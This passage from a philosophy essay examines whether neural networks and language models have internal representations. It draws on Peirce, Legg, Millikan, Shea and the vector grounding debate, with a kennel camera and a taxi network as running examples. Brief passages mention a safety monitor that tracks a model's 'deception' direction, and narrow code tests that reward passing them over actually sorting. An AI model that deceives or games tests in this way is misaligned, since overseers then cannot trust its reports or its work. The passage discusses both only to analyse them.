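which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.8, the error is 0.50 at p = 0.8, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.99, so overconfidence costs more here than having no opinion. For a language model, though, q is the proportion of texts that continue in a certain way, which may differ from the proportion of cases in which the continuation is true.

### Signs as habits

Legg tries to explain how a habit could have anything like the structure of a thought, which Peirce's tram fare and Ramsey's chicken leave unexplained. For her, a sign is itself a habit of connecting a cue with an act and an expected experience. Her best example is Peirce's definition of lithium. A textbook may define lithium by its atomic weight, which doesn't tell anyone how to find it. Peirce instead gives a recipe. One looks for a hard, brittle, glassy mineral that turns a flame crimson, grinds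 it up with lime, puts it through a series of acids, and runs an electric current through the result. This should produce a globule of pinkish, silvery metal that floats on gasoline. Each step pairs an action with something to look out for. If something else happens, either the sample or the concept needs to be re-examined.

Legg uses Peirce's three kinds of sign to find a proposition in a habit like this. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a map does. An index has a real connection with its object, as a pointing finger does. A symbol depends on a general rule, as most words do. In Peirce's theory, a proposition joins an index, which picks something out, to an icon, which describes it, and joining them creates a symbol. Legg argues that habits have the same form. The cue is the index, the act together with the expected experience is the icon, and the general habit that connects them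 is the symbol.

Legg imagines a woman at a Melbourne tram stop who boards whenever her tram pulls up. On Legg's analysis, the habit amounts to a rough proposition that this event calls for certain movements, after which she will be on board. She has boarded trams of different sizes, from different directions, with and without a crowd, so the movements and the expectation are schematic. She can have the habit without words or an inner model of a tram. Legg says explicitly that the schema is the habit itself, not something inside the woman that directs it.

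### How a picture becomes a predicate

The tram habit is general, but most concepts are general in a stronger sense, because they apply to things that don't look alike. In *Concepts in Pragmatism*, a chapter for Schmid and Taieb's *A philosophical history of the concept* (2026), Legg explains the difference with Peirce's example of a yellow chair. The chair we can't help noticing has one exact shade, but the word "yellow" in the judgement "this chair is yellow" covers many shades. Seeing the chair prompts the judgement, which points back at the chair without copying it, so Peirce suggested writing the judgement as a pointing hand followed by "is yellow".

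At first, what follows the hand is an average of the yellow things someone has seen, like the composite photographs that nineteenth-century photographers made by exposing one plate to many faces. In Legg's phrase, pictures become predicates as people make similar judgements about more and more things, and as experience and other speakers correct them.

She mentions the concept "hot" only briefly, but it can be worked through in full, starting from Dewey's child and candle.

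| Situation | Cue | Act | Expected experience | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candle | Bright flicker | Grasp it | Something pleasant | Pain |
| Second candle | Bright flicker | Hold back | No pain | No pain |
| Kettle | Shiny metal | Touch it | A cool surface | Pain |
| Electric torch | Bright light | Hold back | Pain, if touched | An adult holds it unharmed |

After two candles, the child's concept is pictorial, a blend of the flames she has seen. The kettle shows her that things can burn without looking like a flame. She would never have corrected her habit about the torch on her own, because she avoids bright lights and avoiding them doesn't hurt, so she never gets evidence against the habit. A chicken that avoids all caterpillars is in the same position. The child learns because somebody else picks up the torch, which is a good reason for Legg to say that the community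 helps form concepts.

By now a picture can't unify the cues, since a kettle looks no more like a radiator than like many cold things. The cues share what to do about them and what to expect. When the child hears "the soup's hot", she blows on a spoonful that looks just like yesterday's cold soup. Later a thermometer gives her a new cue, a number, and distinguishes temperatures that nobody could tell apart by touch. "Is hot" is now a predicate, because she can apply it to anything she can point to and draw conclusions from it.

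Repetition alone doesn't explain this change, because an average of a thousand pictures is still a picture. Legg's *Habits in Perception* fills the gap with Aaron Massecar's reading of Peirce, on which two things seem alike because we feel compelled to connect them. Resemblance then results from habit and can't explain it, which reverses the picture account. If this applies to networks, two activation patterns become similar because training rewarded similar responses to them. Consistent with this, the smaller taxi network encoded the legal moves before it reliably distinguished intersections. Still, the compulsion can't be arbitrary. A child who connected kettles with pillows would soon have to stop because of what kettles and pillows are like.

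Peirce had some evidence that habits affect perception itself. Someone who stares at a red patch and then looks at a white surface briefly sees green. According to Peirce, experimenters who study this effect gradually become almost unable to see it, presumably because they have learned that the surface isn't green. This is an anecdote from 1902, and the observers might just have been tired or inattentive. In Legg's other, more ordinary example, we see someone in the distance carrying what looks like a football, but when it flies through the air in the wrong way for a football, we see it differently.

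### Replacing representations or explaining them

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whose view is known as radical enactivism, also explain intelligence by skilled activity, but they conclude that simple minds have no representations at all. As Legg presents their argument, real content involves truth, reference and implication, and mere correlation provides none of these. The number of a tree's rings varies with its age, but that doesn't make the rings a true statement about the tree. In their view, adding a consumer, an organism that responds to the sign, doesn't create content either. A stickleback reacts to the red underside of another fish, and red goes with being male, but the reaction doesn't change the relation between the two.

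Hutto and Myin argue that evolution doesn't explain content either. A theory like Ruth Millikan's says that a state's content depends on what organisms evolved to do with it. They object that if the content existed before the organisms evolved, the theory hasn't explained it, and if the organisms' activity creates it, then activity comes first, as the radical enactivists had said. They call this the hard problem of content. They propose instead that a frog is directed at flies because its ancestors ate them, but doesn't represent anything as a fly, which is why it also snaps at pellets. In later work with Glenda Satne, Hutto adds that content that can be true or false appears only when people train one another to make assertions.

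Legg first replies that Hutto and Myin look for a symbol in the tree, such as a general concept of age, and overlook that each ring is an index of the year that caused it. This proves little by itself, because almost everything is an index of its causes. Her stronger point is that, for Peirce, a sign also needs an interpretation, which means that something continues to use the sign for the same object. Her second reply, which also seems right to methodological opponents of stored content, is that minds may produce content by interacting with the world even if the world contains no content for them to collect.

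Both positions reject inner copies and explain the woman's boarding by her skill. They differ in more than wording, though, because Legg is committed to the habit having parts, one that picks out this tram and one that determines how she treats it. If so, the woman should be able to learn that this particular tram is out of service and ignore it without losing her habit of boarding trams. In a creature with only a trained reaction, learning could only strengthen or weaken that reaction.

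On another view called pragmatist, representations are models, judged by whether they are good enough for a purpose. An underground map is good for changing trains and bad for estimating walking times. The grids of points that Duede compared networks with are also models in this sense. This view is pragmatist about what makes a representation good, but it leaves open what makes something a representation, so it is compatible with inner maps. It also requires someone or something to have the purpose, and for a network the candidates include the training procedure, the company and the user.

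The three positions describe the same facts about the taxi network differently. Hutto and Myin could call the network skilled at continuing routes and deny that it contains anything true or false about Manhattan, though their theory is about organisms and may not cover networks. Legg could count the network's general way of responding at each corner as a representation of that corner. Someone who judges models by their purpose could say that the network has a model of the city that is adequate for ordinary trips but less so when there are detours.

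### Inference without perception

The philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, inferentialism, seems to suit language models better than any of these. As Legg explains it, the meaning of "cat" consists in the inferences the word takes part in, such as "if this is a cat, it is not a dog" and "if this is a cat, it grew from a kitten". The theory starts with these inferences and explains reference to actual cats later. Brandom also recognises moves into language, such as seeing an apple and calling it red, and moves out of it, such as reaching for the apple because someone said it was ripe.

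A model trained only on text makes no such entries or exits. It is about the closest thing anyone has built to a speaker whose words get their meaning only from other words. Some of the experiments in the last section also seem to fit inferentialism. Swapping "France" for "China" inside a Claude model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so one could say that the internal state's content is this set of consequences, without first explaining how the state refers to a country.

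Brandom thinks that inference within language is enough for logical words like "not", but that the meaning of "red" depends partly on a reliable tendency to respond to red things. On his view, a text-only model would have at most part of the meaning of "red". A model that also processes images could have more of it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responded to photographs of the bridge.

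His theory also requires an inference to be good, while text statistics only show how common it is. The move from "Australia's capital" to "Sydney" is common but wrong. Someone who asserts a claim also takes on a commitment to defend it or give it up, which Legg describes as part of a public game of giving and asking for reasons. A chatbot may give up a claim when a user objects, but its weights stay the same, so it may well repeat the claim to the next user. It is therefore debatable whether the chatbot has really taken on a commitment.

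A critic can also use Peirce's division of signs to argue that language models have mastered a form of symbol but lack indices and icons. On this view, without indices, nothing ties the models' words to particular objects that could prove them wrong, and without icons, logical and other structure does too little to keep their sentences in order. The claim about icons is hard to defend in full, because the circle of months and the partial world map in a model's activations would be icons in Peirce's sense if the model used the resemblance. The claim about indices is easier to defend. A photograph or a search result does connect a model with a particular thing, but the connection usually ends with the conversation, and the model's habits are rarely corrected by the thing itself.

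### Looking for habits in a network

If a network has habits, the obvious place to look is its weights, since they outlast each run. But the same behaviour can come from different weights. For a unit that replaces negative results with zero, doubling the incoming weights and the constant b doubles the activation, and halving the outgoing weight v cancels the change:

f(2z) · (v/2) = f(z) · v.

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. By Peirce's standard, all these networks have the same habits, because they would respond identically to every input. The weights therefore produce the habits but are not identical to them. The weights also aren't divided into separate parts for separate habits.

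Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, meaning a set of units and weights that together do one job. (Dewey's circuit, which runs through the world, is a different idea.) The attention heads that pass along the lens directions in Claude are a good candidate, since the model needed them to report planted concepts but hardly needed them for ordinary prediction. Finding a circuit shows where a habit is located and lets researchers intervene on it. But nothing in Peirce or Legg suggests that every habit has a location. A habit could be spread across most of a network's layers, or the network could have several parts that can each take over from the others.

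That leaves the pattern of response itself, which fits Peirce's definition best. Let F(x) be the network's output for the input x. A habit would then consist of a set C of inputs, which is the cue, and a rule r such that

F(x) ≈ r(x) for every x in C,

including inputs that nobody has tried. Without some restriction this is as empty as the mappings that Newman complained about, since any network has countless "habits" if C can be any set and r any rule. C has to contain cases that the network itself treats as the same. Similar activations are some evidence of this. Better evidence would be that retraining the network on some members of C also changes its response to the rest.

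Legg's scheme requires an expectation as well as a response. The two are hard to separate in a network that predicts text, because its output is a forecast of the next word and also becomes an act once the program picks a word from it. They are somewhat easier to separate in the taxi network, where the pattern for one intersection, together with a legal move, tends to produce the pattern for the next. The pattern for the present intersection could therefore serve as the cue, the score for each move as the readiness to act, and the shift to the next pattern as the expectation. On this reading, activations are episodes in which the network exercises its habits, and they can still represent something, but only as parts of those episodes.

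There may be no good answer to when a network first has such a habit. Peirce faced a similar question about the first time someone thinks of red. He compared thinking of red to dipping a triangle, point downwards, into water. At any moment, the water's surface meets the triangle along a line. If that line is at a distance a above the point, there were earlier lines at a/2, a/4 and so on, so there is no first line. Training proceeds in separate steps rather than continuously, but the steps are so small that choosing one as the beginning of the habit would be arbitrary.

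### Responding to what isn't there

Habits seem to need something to respond to, but people can think about things that are absent, as when they remember dead relatives, imagine dragons or plan holidays. This is probably the most common objection to theories that explain the mind by skilled interaction with the environment. Peirce describes such a case. Bored while waiting at a railway station, he reads the advertisements and compares trains and routes he never expects to take, pretending to hesitate between them. He argues that this pretended hesitation still ends in a decision about how he would act, and that a habit already covers circumstances that may never occur.

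This explains what he gains from the exercise, but not how he carries it out. While he compares the routes, none of the trains is there to act as a cue. Legg's answer depends on icons, which are structures that resemble a situation and so let someone try out actions on them. She cites the cognitive scientists Daniel Williams and Lincoln Colling, who call systems that do this emulators, but she worries that their account comes too close to a theory of inner copies. She thinks a cue is also needed to explain why an icon matters at this moment, and a habit to explain how it applies to new cases.

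Her worry is fair, but she makes the same concession in her answer. If the icon is just the habit, it can't also be something that the planner consults before acting. If the planner does consult it, an internal structure is standing in for an absent route, much as the rat's place cells are supposed to do while the rat sits still. The most plausible version of the habit account includes such structures and allows one habit's product to be the next habit's cue. Answering the question about the animal that spins webs worked roughly like this, with an internal state for "spider" as the cue for the number of legs.

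The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for Hutto and Myin than for Legg. She can treat the spider state as a sign because it has a cause, a use and an expected result. Hutto and Myin would have to explain how a system without content gets from the web to the number eight, or reply that any system that can answer the question has already learned from people who make assertions.

### One belief and many actions

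The other classic objection is that a belief alone does not determine an action. Someone who believes that a caterpillar is poisonous will leave it alone if they want to live, but may feed it to a rival they want dead. Ramsey acknowledges this a few pages after the chicken example, where he writes that a given belief does not always lead to the same action, and may lead to none except in particular circumstances.

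The usual reply is to count the desire among the circumstances in which someone acts. To believe that p is to be disposed, for any desire d, to act in ways that would satisfy d if p were true. Leaving the caterpillar alone and serving it in a salad can then express the same belief, that it is poisonous, combined with different desires. Ramsey's rule for the chicken is the special case in which the desire never changes, because whether avoiding these caterpillars is useful depends on the chicken wanting to stay alive.

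This reply raises a problem, because desires are no easier to observe than beliefs. A chicken that refuses a caterpillar may think it poisonous, or may think it harmless and not be hungry. If we watch for longer and see it refuse only this kind of caterpillar and eat everything else, we can rule out a lack of hunger. The poisoner's case is harder, because poisoning the salad also depends on beliefs about what the rival eats and what poison does to people. We have to work out someone's beliefs and desires together, from many actions, and can't translate a single belief into behaviour by itself.

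In the taxi network, the destination corresponds to the desire, since the right move from a corner depends on where the taxi is going. With 4,580 intersections, there are almost 21 million pairs of a present corner and a different destination. The network could not learn a separate habit for each pair, because many pairs would never come up in training. It does better with a state for the present corner that it can combine with any destination. The teleportation edit, which changed the corner but not the destination, suggests that the network has such a state.

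A reusable state of this kind is more than the word "habit" suggests, and it closely resembles the vehicles described in the picture and feature accounts. A pragmatist can still accept it. Ramsey thought that the importance of a belief lies in its causes and effects rather than its intrinsic nature, and the state for a corner fits that description if it is about the corner only because of how the network arrives at it and which moves it then helps to select. But a pragmatist can't treat every internal state as just a stage in one fixed response, because some states contribute to millions of different responses.

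## What makes an internal state mistaken

The taxi network can be in the internal state for one corner while the taxi is at another. Calling this a mistake assumes that the state is still about the first corner. If the state were instead about both corners, or about whatever produces it, the network would never be wrong about where it is. An account of representation has to rule out these readings, because being able to be wrong is a large part of what separates a representation from an ordinary effect. For example, a tree that is one ring short because of a drought isn't mistaken about its age.

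Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also argue, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that systems use their representations as sources of information, so wrong information can lead them to act wrongly. In a well-known illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there, and brain cells that normally respond to edges become active. If nothing else in the brain corrects the error, someone might reach out to touch the edge.

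### Wolves, huskies and snow

Suppose a company trains a network on labelled photographs of wolves and huskies, and installs it in a camera at the gate of a sled-dog kennel. The gate shuts when a certain internal state is active, or "fires". In a test on new photographs, the state fires for 95 of 100 wolves and 20 of 100 huskies. Those 20 huskies were all standing in snow, and the other 80 were on bare ground. Some of the wolves were in snow and others were on bare ground, so the state doesn't simply detect snow.

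The obvious description is that the state represents wolves, with 20 false alarms and five misses. But we could also say that it represents "wolf or husky in snow", which makes all 20 false alarms correct. If the five missed wolves were the only ones lying down, changing the description to "wolf on its feet or husky in snow" removes those errors too. As Landau and Keren explain, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content that avoids error has the form "this or that".

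If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents the disjunction. The table uses the measure of information from Yetman's conditions, which is how much the state reduces our uncertainty about whether a description fits a photograph.

| Possible content | Photographs it fits | False alarms | Misses | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.48 bits |
| Wolf or husky in snow | 120 | 0 | 5 | 0.83 bits |
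| Wolf on its feet or husky in snow | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 bits |

The last row reaches the maximum for a state that fires 115 times in 200. No other content can score higher than "whatever makes the state fire", and a state with that content is never wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two attempts to repair the correlation view. In his early work, Fred Dretske held that a state's content is the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so later firings can be errors. On this view, the state meant "wolf" if the training photographs included no huskies in snow. The weakness is that a husky in snow would also have set it off during training, had there been one. It's hard to see why the chance absence of such photographs should settle what the state means.

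Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras do. Similarly, if the company added snowy huskies to the training photographs, the state would probably stop firing for huskies but would still fire for wolves. But suppose the state responds to a certain look, which wolves nearly always have and huskies have only in snow. Then both animals trigger the state through that look, and neither animal's effect on it depends on the other's.

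The picture account seems to explain mistakes better, because a map can be accurate while someone misjudges their position on it. Suppose the network's states for different animals form a map, with "wolf" near "coyote" and "husky" near "malamute". If a husky activates the wolf state, the network has put it in the wrong place on the map. But this assumes that the map represents which animals are related. If it represents which animals look alike, a husky in snow belongs among the wolves. Newman's objection implies that structure alone doesn't determine which of these relations the states represent. Requiring the system to exploit the correspondence between its states and the animals helps, but only once we know what the system is supposed to achieve with it.

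### What training selected the state for

Ruth Millikan and, in his later work, Dretske use the biological idea of function to explain how a representation can be mistaken. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are still hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped still has this function but fails to perform it. On their approach, called teleosemantics, an internal state can be wrong because it can fail to do what evolution or learning selected it to do.

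Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, like evolution, provides a standard of success and failure, because both processes favour whatever serves a goal. They think it is irrelevant here that biological mutations are random while training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

This gives a reason to read the state in the kennel example as "wolf" rather than "wolf or husky in snow". Training kept the state because firing for wolves helped the network classify photographs correctly. Firing for huskies never helped, so it doesn't explain why the state is there, and the 20 false alarms are errors.

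Dretske and Millikan would reach this answer in different ways. Dretske would ask what the state indicated when learning gave it control over behaviour. Millikan would ask what had to be true for the system that uses the state, its consumer, to do its job. The standard example is a toad that snaps at flies. Karen Neander, whose view is close to Dretske's, thinks the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly. A follower of Millikan will say the toad is mistaken about the pellet, because snapping helps a toad only if it catches food.

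On the indicator view, the camera's state might represent an animal with a certain look, in which case the 20 huskies are no longer errors, because they had that look. Millikan's view avoids this but has another problem. There was no gate during training, so the consumer was the network's last layer, which succeeded whenever its output matched the label on the photograph. A "wolf" output therefore succeeded only if someone had labelled the photograph "wolf". This means the state represents wolves only because the labellers used "wolf" for wolves. If they had carelessly put "wolf" on every large grey dog, firing for those dogs would have been a success.

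### When acting on a state fails

For a pragmatist, an internal state is mistaken when acting on it fails and the state is open to correction. Suppose a neural network controls a gate meant to keep out wolves, and one snowy evening it shuts the gate on the owner's husky. The owner hears the dog howling, lets it in, and sends the photograph to the company so that the network can be retrained. If the animal had been a wolf, there would have been nothing to correct. This fits Legg's account of a habit, which includes an expectation that may turn out to be wrong in experience.

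Teleosemantics and pragmatism both judge a state by what it leads to, not by what it resembles or what usually causes it. Both also have to separate the state's faults from faults elsewhere. If the network correctly detects a wolf but the gate jams open, the action fails because of the hinge, and retraining the network wouldn't fix it. If the network mistakes a husky for a wolf and the husky happens to have rabies, shutting it out is a good result, but the state was still wrong.

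One difference is that Millikan's functions depend on what a state has already done, while the pragmatist's corrections are still to come. Suppose the kennel sells its camera to a sheep farmer who wants to keep out every large dog. On Millikan's view, shutting out huskies remains a mistake until new training or long use gives the state a new function. For a pragmatist, it stops being a mistake on the day of the sale, and letting in the other 80 becomes one. The farmer can use the pragmatist's answer to decide what to complain about, but Millikan's is more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the camera lets those huskies in.

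The two views also differ over errors that aren't worth correcting. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that an animal may be better off with a predator detector that gives many false alarms. Suppose that missing a predator costs 100 and fleeing for no reason costs 1. With a probability p that a predator is there, fleeing is the better choice whenever

100p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. An animal could flee 90 times for nothing for each real predator and still be doing the right thing. On Millikan's view, the state says "predator" and is wrong 90 times out of 91, although it is working as well as it can. A pragmatist has trouble calling these mistakes, because a less nervous habit would be worse. The best reply is probably that the animal only ever expects that there may be a predator, which is true each time. But this gives the state a different content from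 Millikan's.

### Shea's task functions

Exploited correspondence is only one part of Nicholas Shea's theory, which has two steps. The first is to find the system's task function, an outcome that the system brings about from a range of starting points and in varied conditions, and that evolution or learning has stabilised or a designer intended. The second is to find the relation between the system's internal states and the world that explains how it achieves this outcome. This relation, which can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, determines what the states represent. A state misrepresents when the relation doesn't hold on a particular occasion.

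The camera's task, as its designers intended, is to shut the gate on wolves and leave it open for huskies. In the test it would have done this in 95 + 80 = 175 of 200 cases. The state's correlation with wolves fully explains this result, because the gate does the right thing exactly when the state fires for a wolf or doesn't fire for a husky. The correlation with "wolf or husky in snow" is stronger, at 0.83 bits against 0.48, but it explains less. For the 20 huskies in snow, the state matches this description every time, yet the gate does the wrong thing. Shea therefore has a principled reason to choose the weaker correlation with wolves.

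This also deals with the labels, at least for a designed system, because the company wanted to recognise wolves and used the labels only as a means. But if every wolf near the kennel is dangerous and no husky is, the theory doesn't settle whether the state represents "wolf" or "dangerous animal", since both explain the gate's success equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who draw on Shea, think philosophers have worried too much about this, because if the purpose of content is to explain how a system works, it only needs to be as exact as the explanation requires.

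### Duplicates without a history

Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment challenges any theory that depends on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has selected any of his internal states, so on a strict version of teleosemantics he has no thoughts about anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first, but says they acquire it as he deals with his surroundings and learns from success and failure.

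A copied network is a much easier case, because it inherits the functions of the original. When a company installs the same weights in a thousand cameras, each camera has those weights because they worked in the original, just as a child has a heart because its ancestors' hearts worked.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new language model whose random starting weights happen, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, to equal those of a fully trained model. They say that the lucky model's states represent nothing, because there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a short period of training would begin to change this.

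In a variant, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also trained on people's ratings of its accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the first model's states can have whatever content text prediction provides, but not the content that the ratings gave the second model's states. On this view, two models with identical weights can represent different things, much as a banknote differs from a perfect forgery. Every probe or intervention would give the same result on both models. If this is right, researchers can't establish what a network represents without knowing how it was trained.

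By Peirce's standard, however, the two networks have the same habits. If a camera with lucky weights shuts out a husky and the owner is ready to have it retrained, the pragmatist can call the camera mistaken on its first evening. This seems the better answer about the lucky camera, but teleosemantics better explains why an ordinary camera works, since its success comes from its training, while the lucky camera's success is a coincidence.

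### What corrects a language model

The kennel camera receives pictures of animals, but a language model trained on text receives only words, so it is less clear whether its states can be mistaken about anything other than words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked a similar question about older AI programs, which worked with symbols. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition only leads to more unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a neural network's lists of numbers can be about dogs or uranium in their own right, and not only because people interpret them that way. They call this the vector grounding problem.

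*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and training must have selected it for carrying that information. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but they can still think about it. A model can likewise get information about the world from its training text, which comes from people who deal with the world. The selection condition is harder to meet, because it depends on what counts as success in training.

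In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, text alone corrects the model, so the facts influence it only as far as the text agrees with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that this may sometimes be enough, because the same situation can be described in many ways. If ten situations each have a thousand descriptions, a model can memorise 10,000 continuations, or it can work out which situation is being described and learn ten. Training should favour the second method, as long as recognising the situation isn't too hard.

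Their main example is Othello-GPT, a 2022 network that learned to continue lists of Othello moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to domains like this one, where strict rules connect the moves with the position. The argument may not always hold even in those domains, since the taxi network trained on shortest paths apparently did well without much of a map.

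In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who care only about accuracy. Training then keeps internal states that help the model give true answers, so success depends on the facts. But judges can reward only what they believe, as the case of Poland's capital showed. If they are right about 90% of the answers, "tracks the truth" explains their approval in 90% of cases, while "tracks what the judges believe" explains it in all of them. This is the same problem as with wolves and labels. The designers presumably wanted truth, which favours the first description on Shea's theory, but training rewards answers that match the judges' mistaken beliefs as much as those that match their correct ones. It also matters whether the judges check the answers. A judge who looks up a train time in the timetable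 still relies on text, but if a judge tries a recipe before rating it, the rating depends partly on how the dish turns out.

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer to a mathematical problem with a known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual answer. For code, the check makes direct contact with something outside the text, because running a program shows whether it sorts a list. The correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on opinion either, though the check may only compare two strings of symbols, and the answer key can contain errors. The tests can also be too narrow. If they use only three lists, a program that contains the three sorted lists and does no sorting will pass, so training rewards passing the tests rather than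 sorting. Success at sorting lists also does little to correct what the model has learned about wolves or capitals.

### Is the connection borrowed?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to giving the ratings so much importance. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, so it would be odd if a comparatively minor later stage determined whether its states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate. Some very simple organisms have states with content, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness without adding much skill.

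On this reply, having content is a modest achievement for a state. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to things if this isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it isn't, since the brain cells that represent edges don't understand edges either. But it does give us a basis for saying that a state is wrong about the world, and not merely that we dislike its output.

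Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a more serious objection. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, but a language model's errors have no such consequences for the model. Instead, a person with experience of the world reads and judges its answer, then sends back a score. Cojocariu argues that the model is connected to the world only through this person. He adds that a fly controls the frog's detector from moment to moment, so the detector stops responding when the fly is gone, while a model's states for fire developed without any fire being present.

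The last point would also count against most people's thoughts about uranium. The point about borrowing is harder to answer. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on people for information. But the model's states could still have content. A student who learns about uranium only from a teacher's marks on her essays also has a borrowed connection to it, and she can still be wrong about it.

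Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words differently, because "outside" now means a deadly near-vacuum. The model still recommends stepping outside for some fresh air, and will do so until someone trains it on texts written by the settlers. He concludes that its states follow text about a world and not the world itself. But the advice is dangerous because it implies something false about Mars, so the example seems to assume that the model can be wrong about Mars. A settler who has just arrived might also try to open a window, but would quickly learn from the conditions there, which the model can't do.

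A language model isn't corrected by a robot's failures just because it directs the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model divides an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. The designers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's failures never corrected it.

### Frozen weights

If the content of a language model's internal states depends on their functions, keeping the weights fixed after training doesn't affect that content. The states keep the functions that training gave them and can still fail to perform them. Fixed weights are more of a problem for a pragmatist, who holds that a state can be mistaken only if it is open to correction.

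Suppose the kennel's camera keeps its weights on a chip that nobody can rewrite, and it shuts out the same husky every snowy night for ten years. The camera still seems mistaken even though nobody can improve it, and it would be strange to say that it stopped being mistaken on the day the company lost its training software. So the pragmatist should count a response as mistaken if a different one would have served the purpose better, even if nobody will or can correct it. This removes the difficulty, but the pragmatist now needs to say where the purpose comes from. The likely answers are the designers, the users and the history of training, and by this point the view is quite close to Shea's.

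A frozen model can still accept a correction for the length of a conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work suggesting that networks given a series of examples can carry out something like a learning procedure in their activations, which they think may even give the activations temporary functions. Cojocariu replies that this learning takes place even more completely within language than other kinds do. Only a general habit of accepting corrections lasts beyond the conversation, and it is as rigidly fixed in the weights as every other habit. If the model gives in too easily to users who are wrong, no user can correct that habit by pointing it out. So a frozen network has habits that can be mistaken, but it can revise them permanently only together with the people who can retrain it.

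### When an error looks like a second meaning

These distinctions create a practical problem for interpretability. The usual way to name an internal state is by what activates it. An outsider who named the kennel camera's state this way would find that "wolf" fits only 83% of the firings, while "wolf or husky in snow" fits all of them, so the second name would score better. The method therefore tends to count regular errors as part of a state's meaning, and it can make a state with one meaning and some mistakes look like a state with two meanings.

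To distinguish a wolf state that fires mistakenly for huskies from a state that covers both animals, researchers can look at what the network does next. For example, a network that sharpens blurred photographs might contain a state that fires when it receives a blurred husky in snow. If the network then adds a wolf's narrow chest and yellow eyes, its later layers are using the state as a sign of a wolf, and the state is probably mistaken. If the network restores an accurate husky, the state more likely covers both animals, and other states carry the information that distinguishes them. Researchers can also use the training data to check whether firing for huskies ever helped.

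Sometimes a disjunction is the right description of what a state represents. Training reduces the error of the whole network and doesn't require each state to respond to only one kind of thing. A network can classify animals perfectly with states that each respond to several unrelated things, provided that later layers combine them correctly. Anyone who only wants to predict when a state will be active can use the disjunctive description without deciding whether any of its activations are mistakes.

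Whether an internal state is mistaken affects how to repair the model. Suppose a safety team monitors a model using a direction that is active when the model deceives someone, and finds that the direction is also active when the model writes fiction. If the model is mistaking fiction for deception, further training on the difference could remove the false alarms. If the direction represents saying untrue things, it is working correctly in both cases, and the team needs to look for a different direction to monitor.

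## Explicit states and tacit dispositions

A safety team can monitor a direction for deception only if the model has one. But a model could regularly deceive people without a separate internal state carrying the information that it is doing so, just as a person can be habitually rude without thinking about rudeness. That information would then be tacit, showing only in how the model is disposed to behave. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how much knowledge is tacit in this way.

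### Rules that nobody consults

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend. According to this legend, acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it, so a good chess player thinks of a principle before moving a piece. Ryle argued that this can't be true of every intelligent act:

- If the legend is right, an act is intelligent only when the agent has first considered a rule for it.
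- Considering a rule is also an act, and people can do it well or badly. A player can think of the wrong principle, or of the right one at the wrong moment.
- To consider the rule intelligently, the player would have to consider another rule first, about which rules to consider, and so on without end.
- Nobody can finish an endless series of thoughts before moving a pawn, but people do play chess intelligently.

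Some intelligent acts must therefore come from a skill that doesn't consist in consulting rules. Ryle applied the same reasoning to logic, following a story by Lewis Carroll. A student might accept the premises of an argument but not see that the conclusion follows. Adding a premise that it does won't help, because the student then has to see what follows from that premise.

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected to the assumption that people must consider a fact before acting on it. People who open a door use their knowledge that turning the knob will open it, but they don't usually consider this fact first. If a known fact can guide an act directly, the endless series never begins. This is a good objection to Ryle's wider claim that skill isn't knowledge of facts. But it also means that something in the person responds correctly to the fact without thinking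 about it. Neural networks always work this way, since a later layer multiplies the activations it receives by weights.

### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett, who had studied with Ryle, applied the regress to machines in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983). He counted information as explicit only if a structure in the right place carries it and the system has a mechanism for reading that structure. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, so a program that stores Euclid's axioms contains his theorems implicitly. Tacit information is know-how a system has because of how it works.

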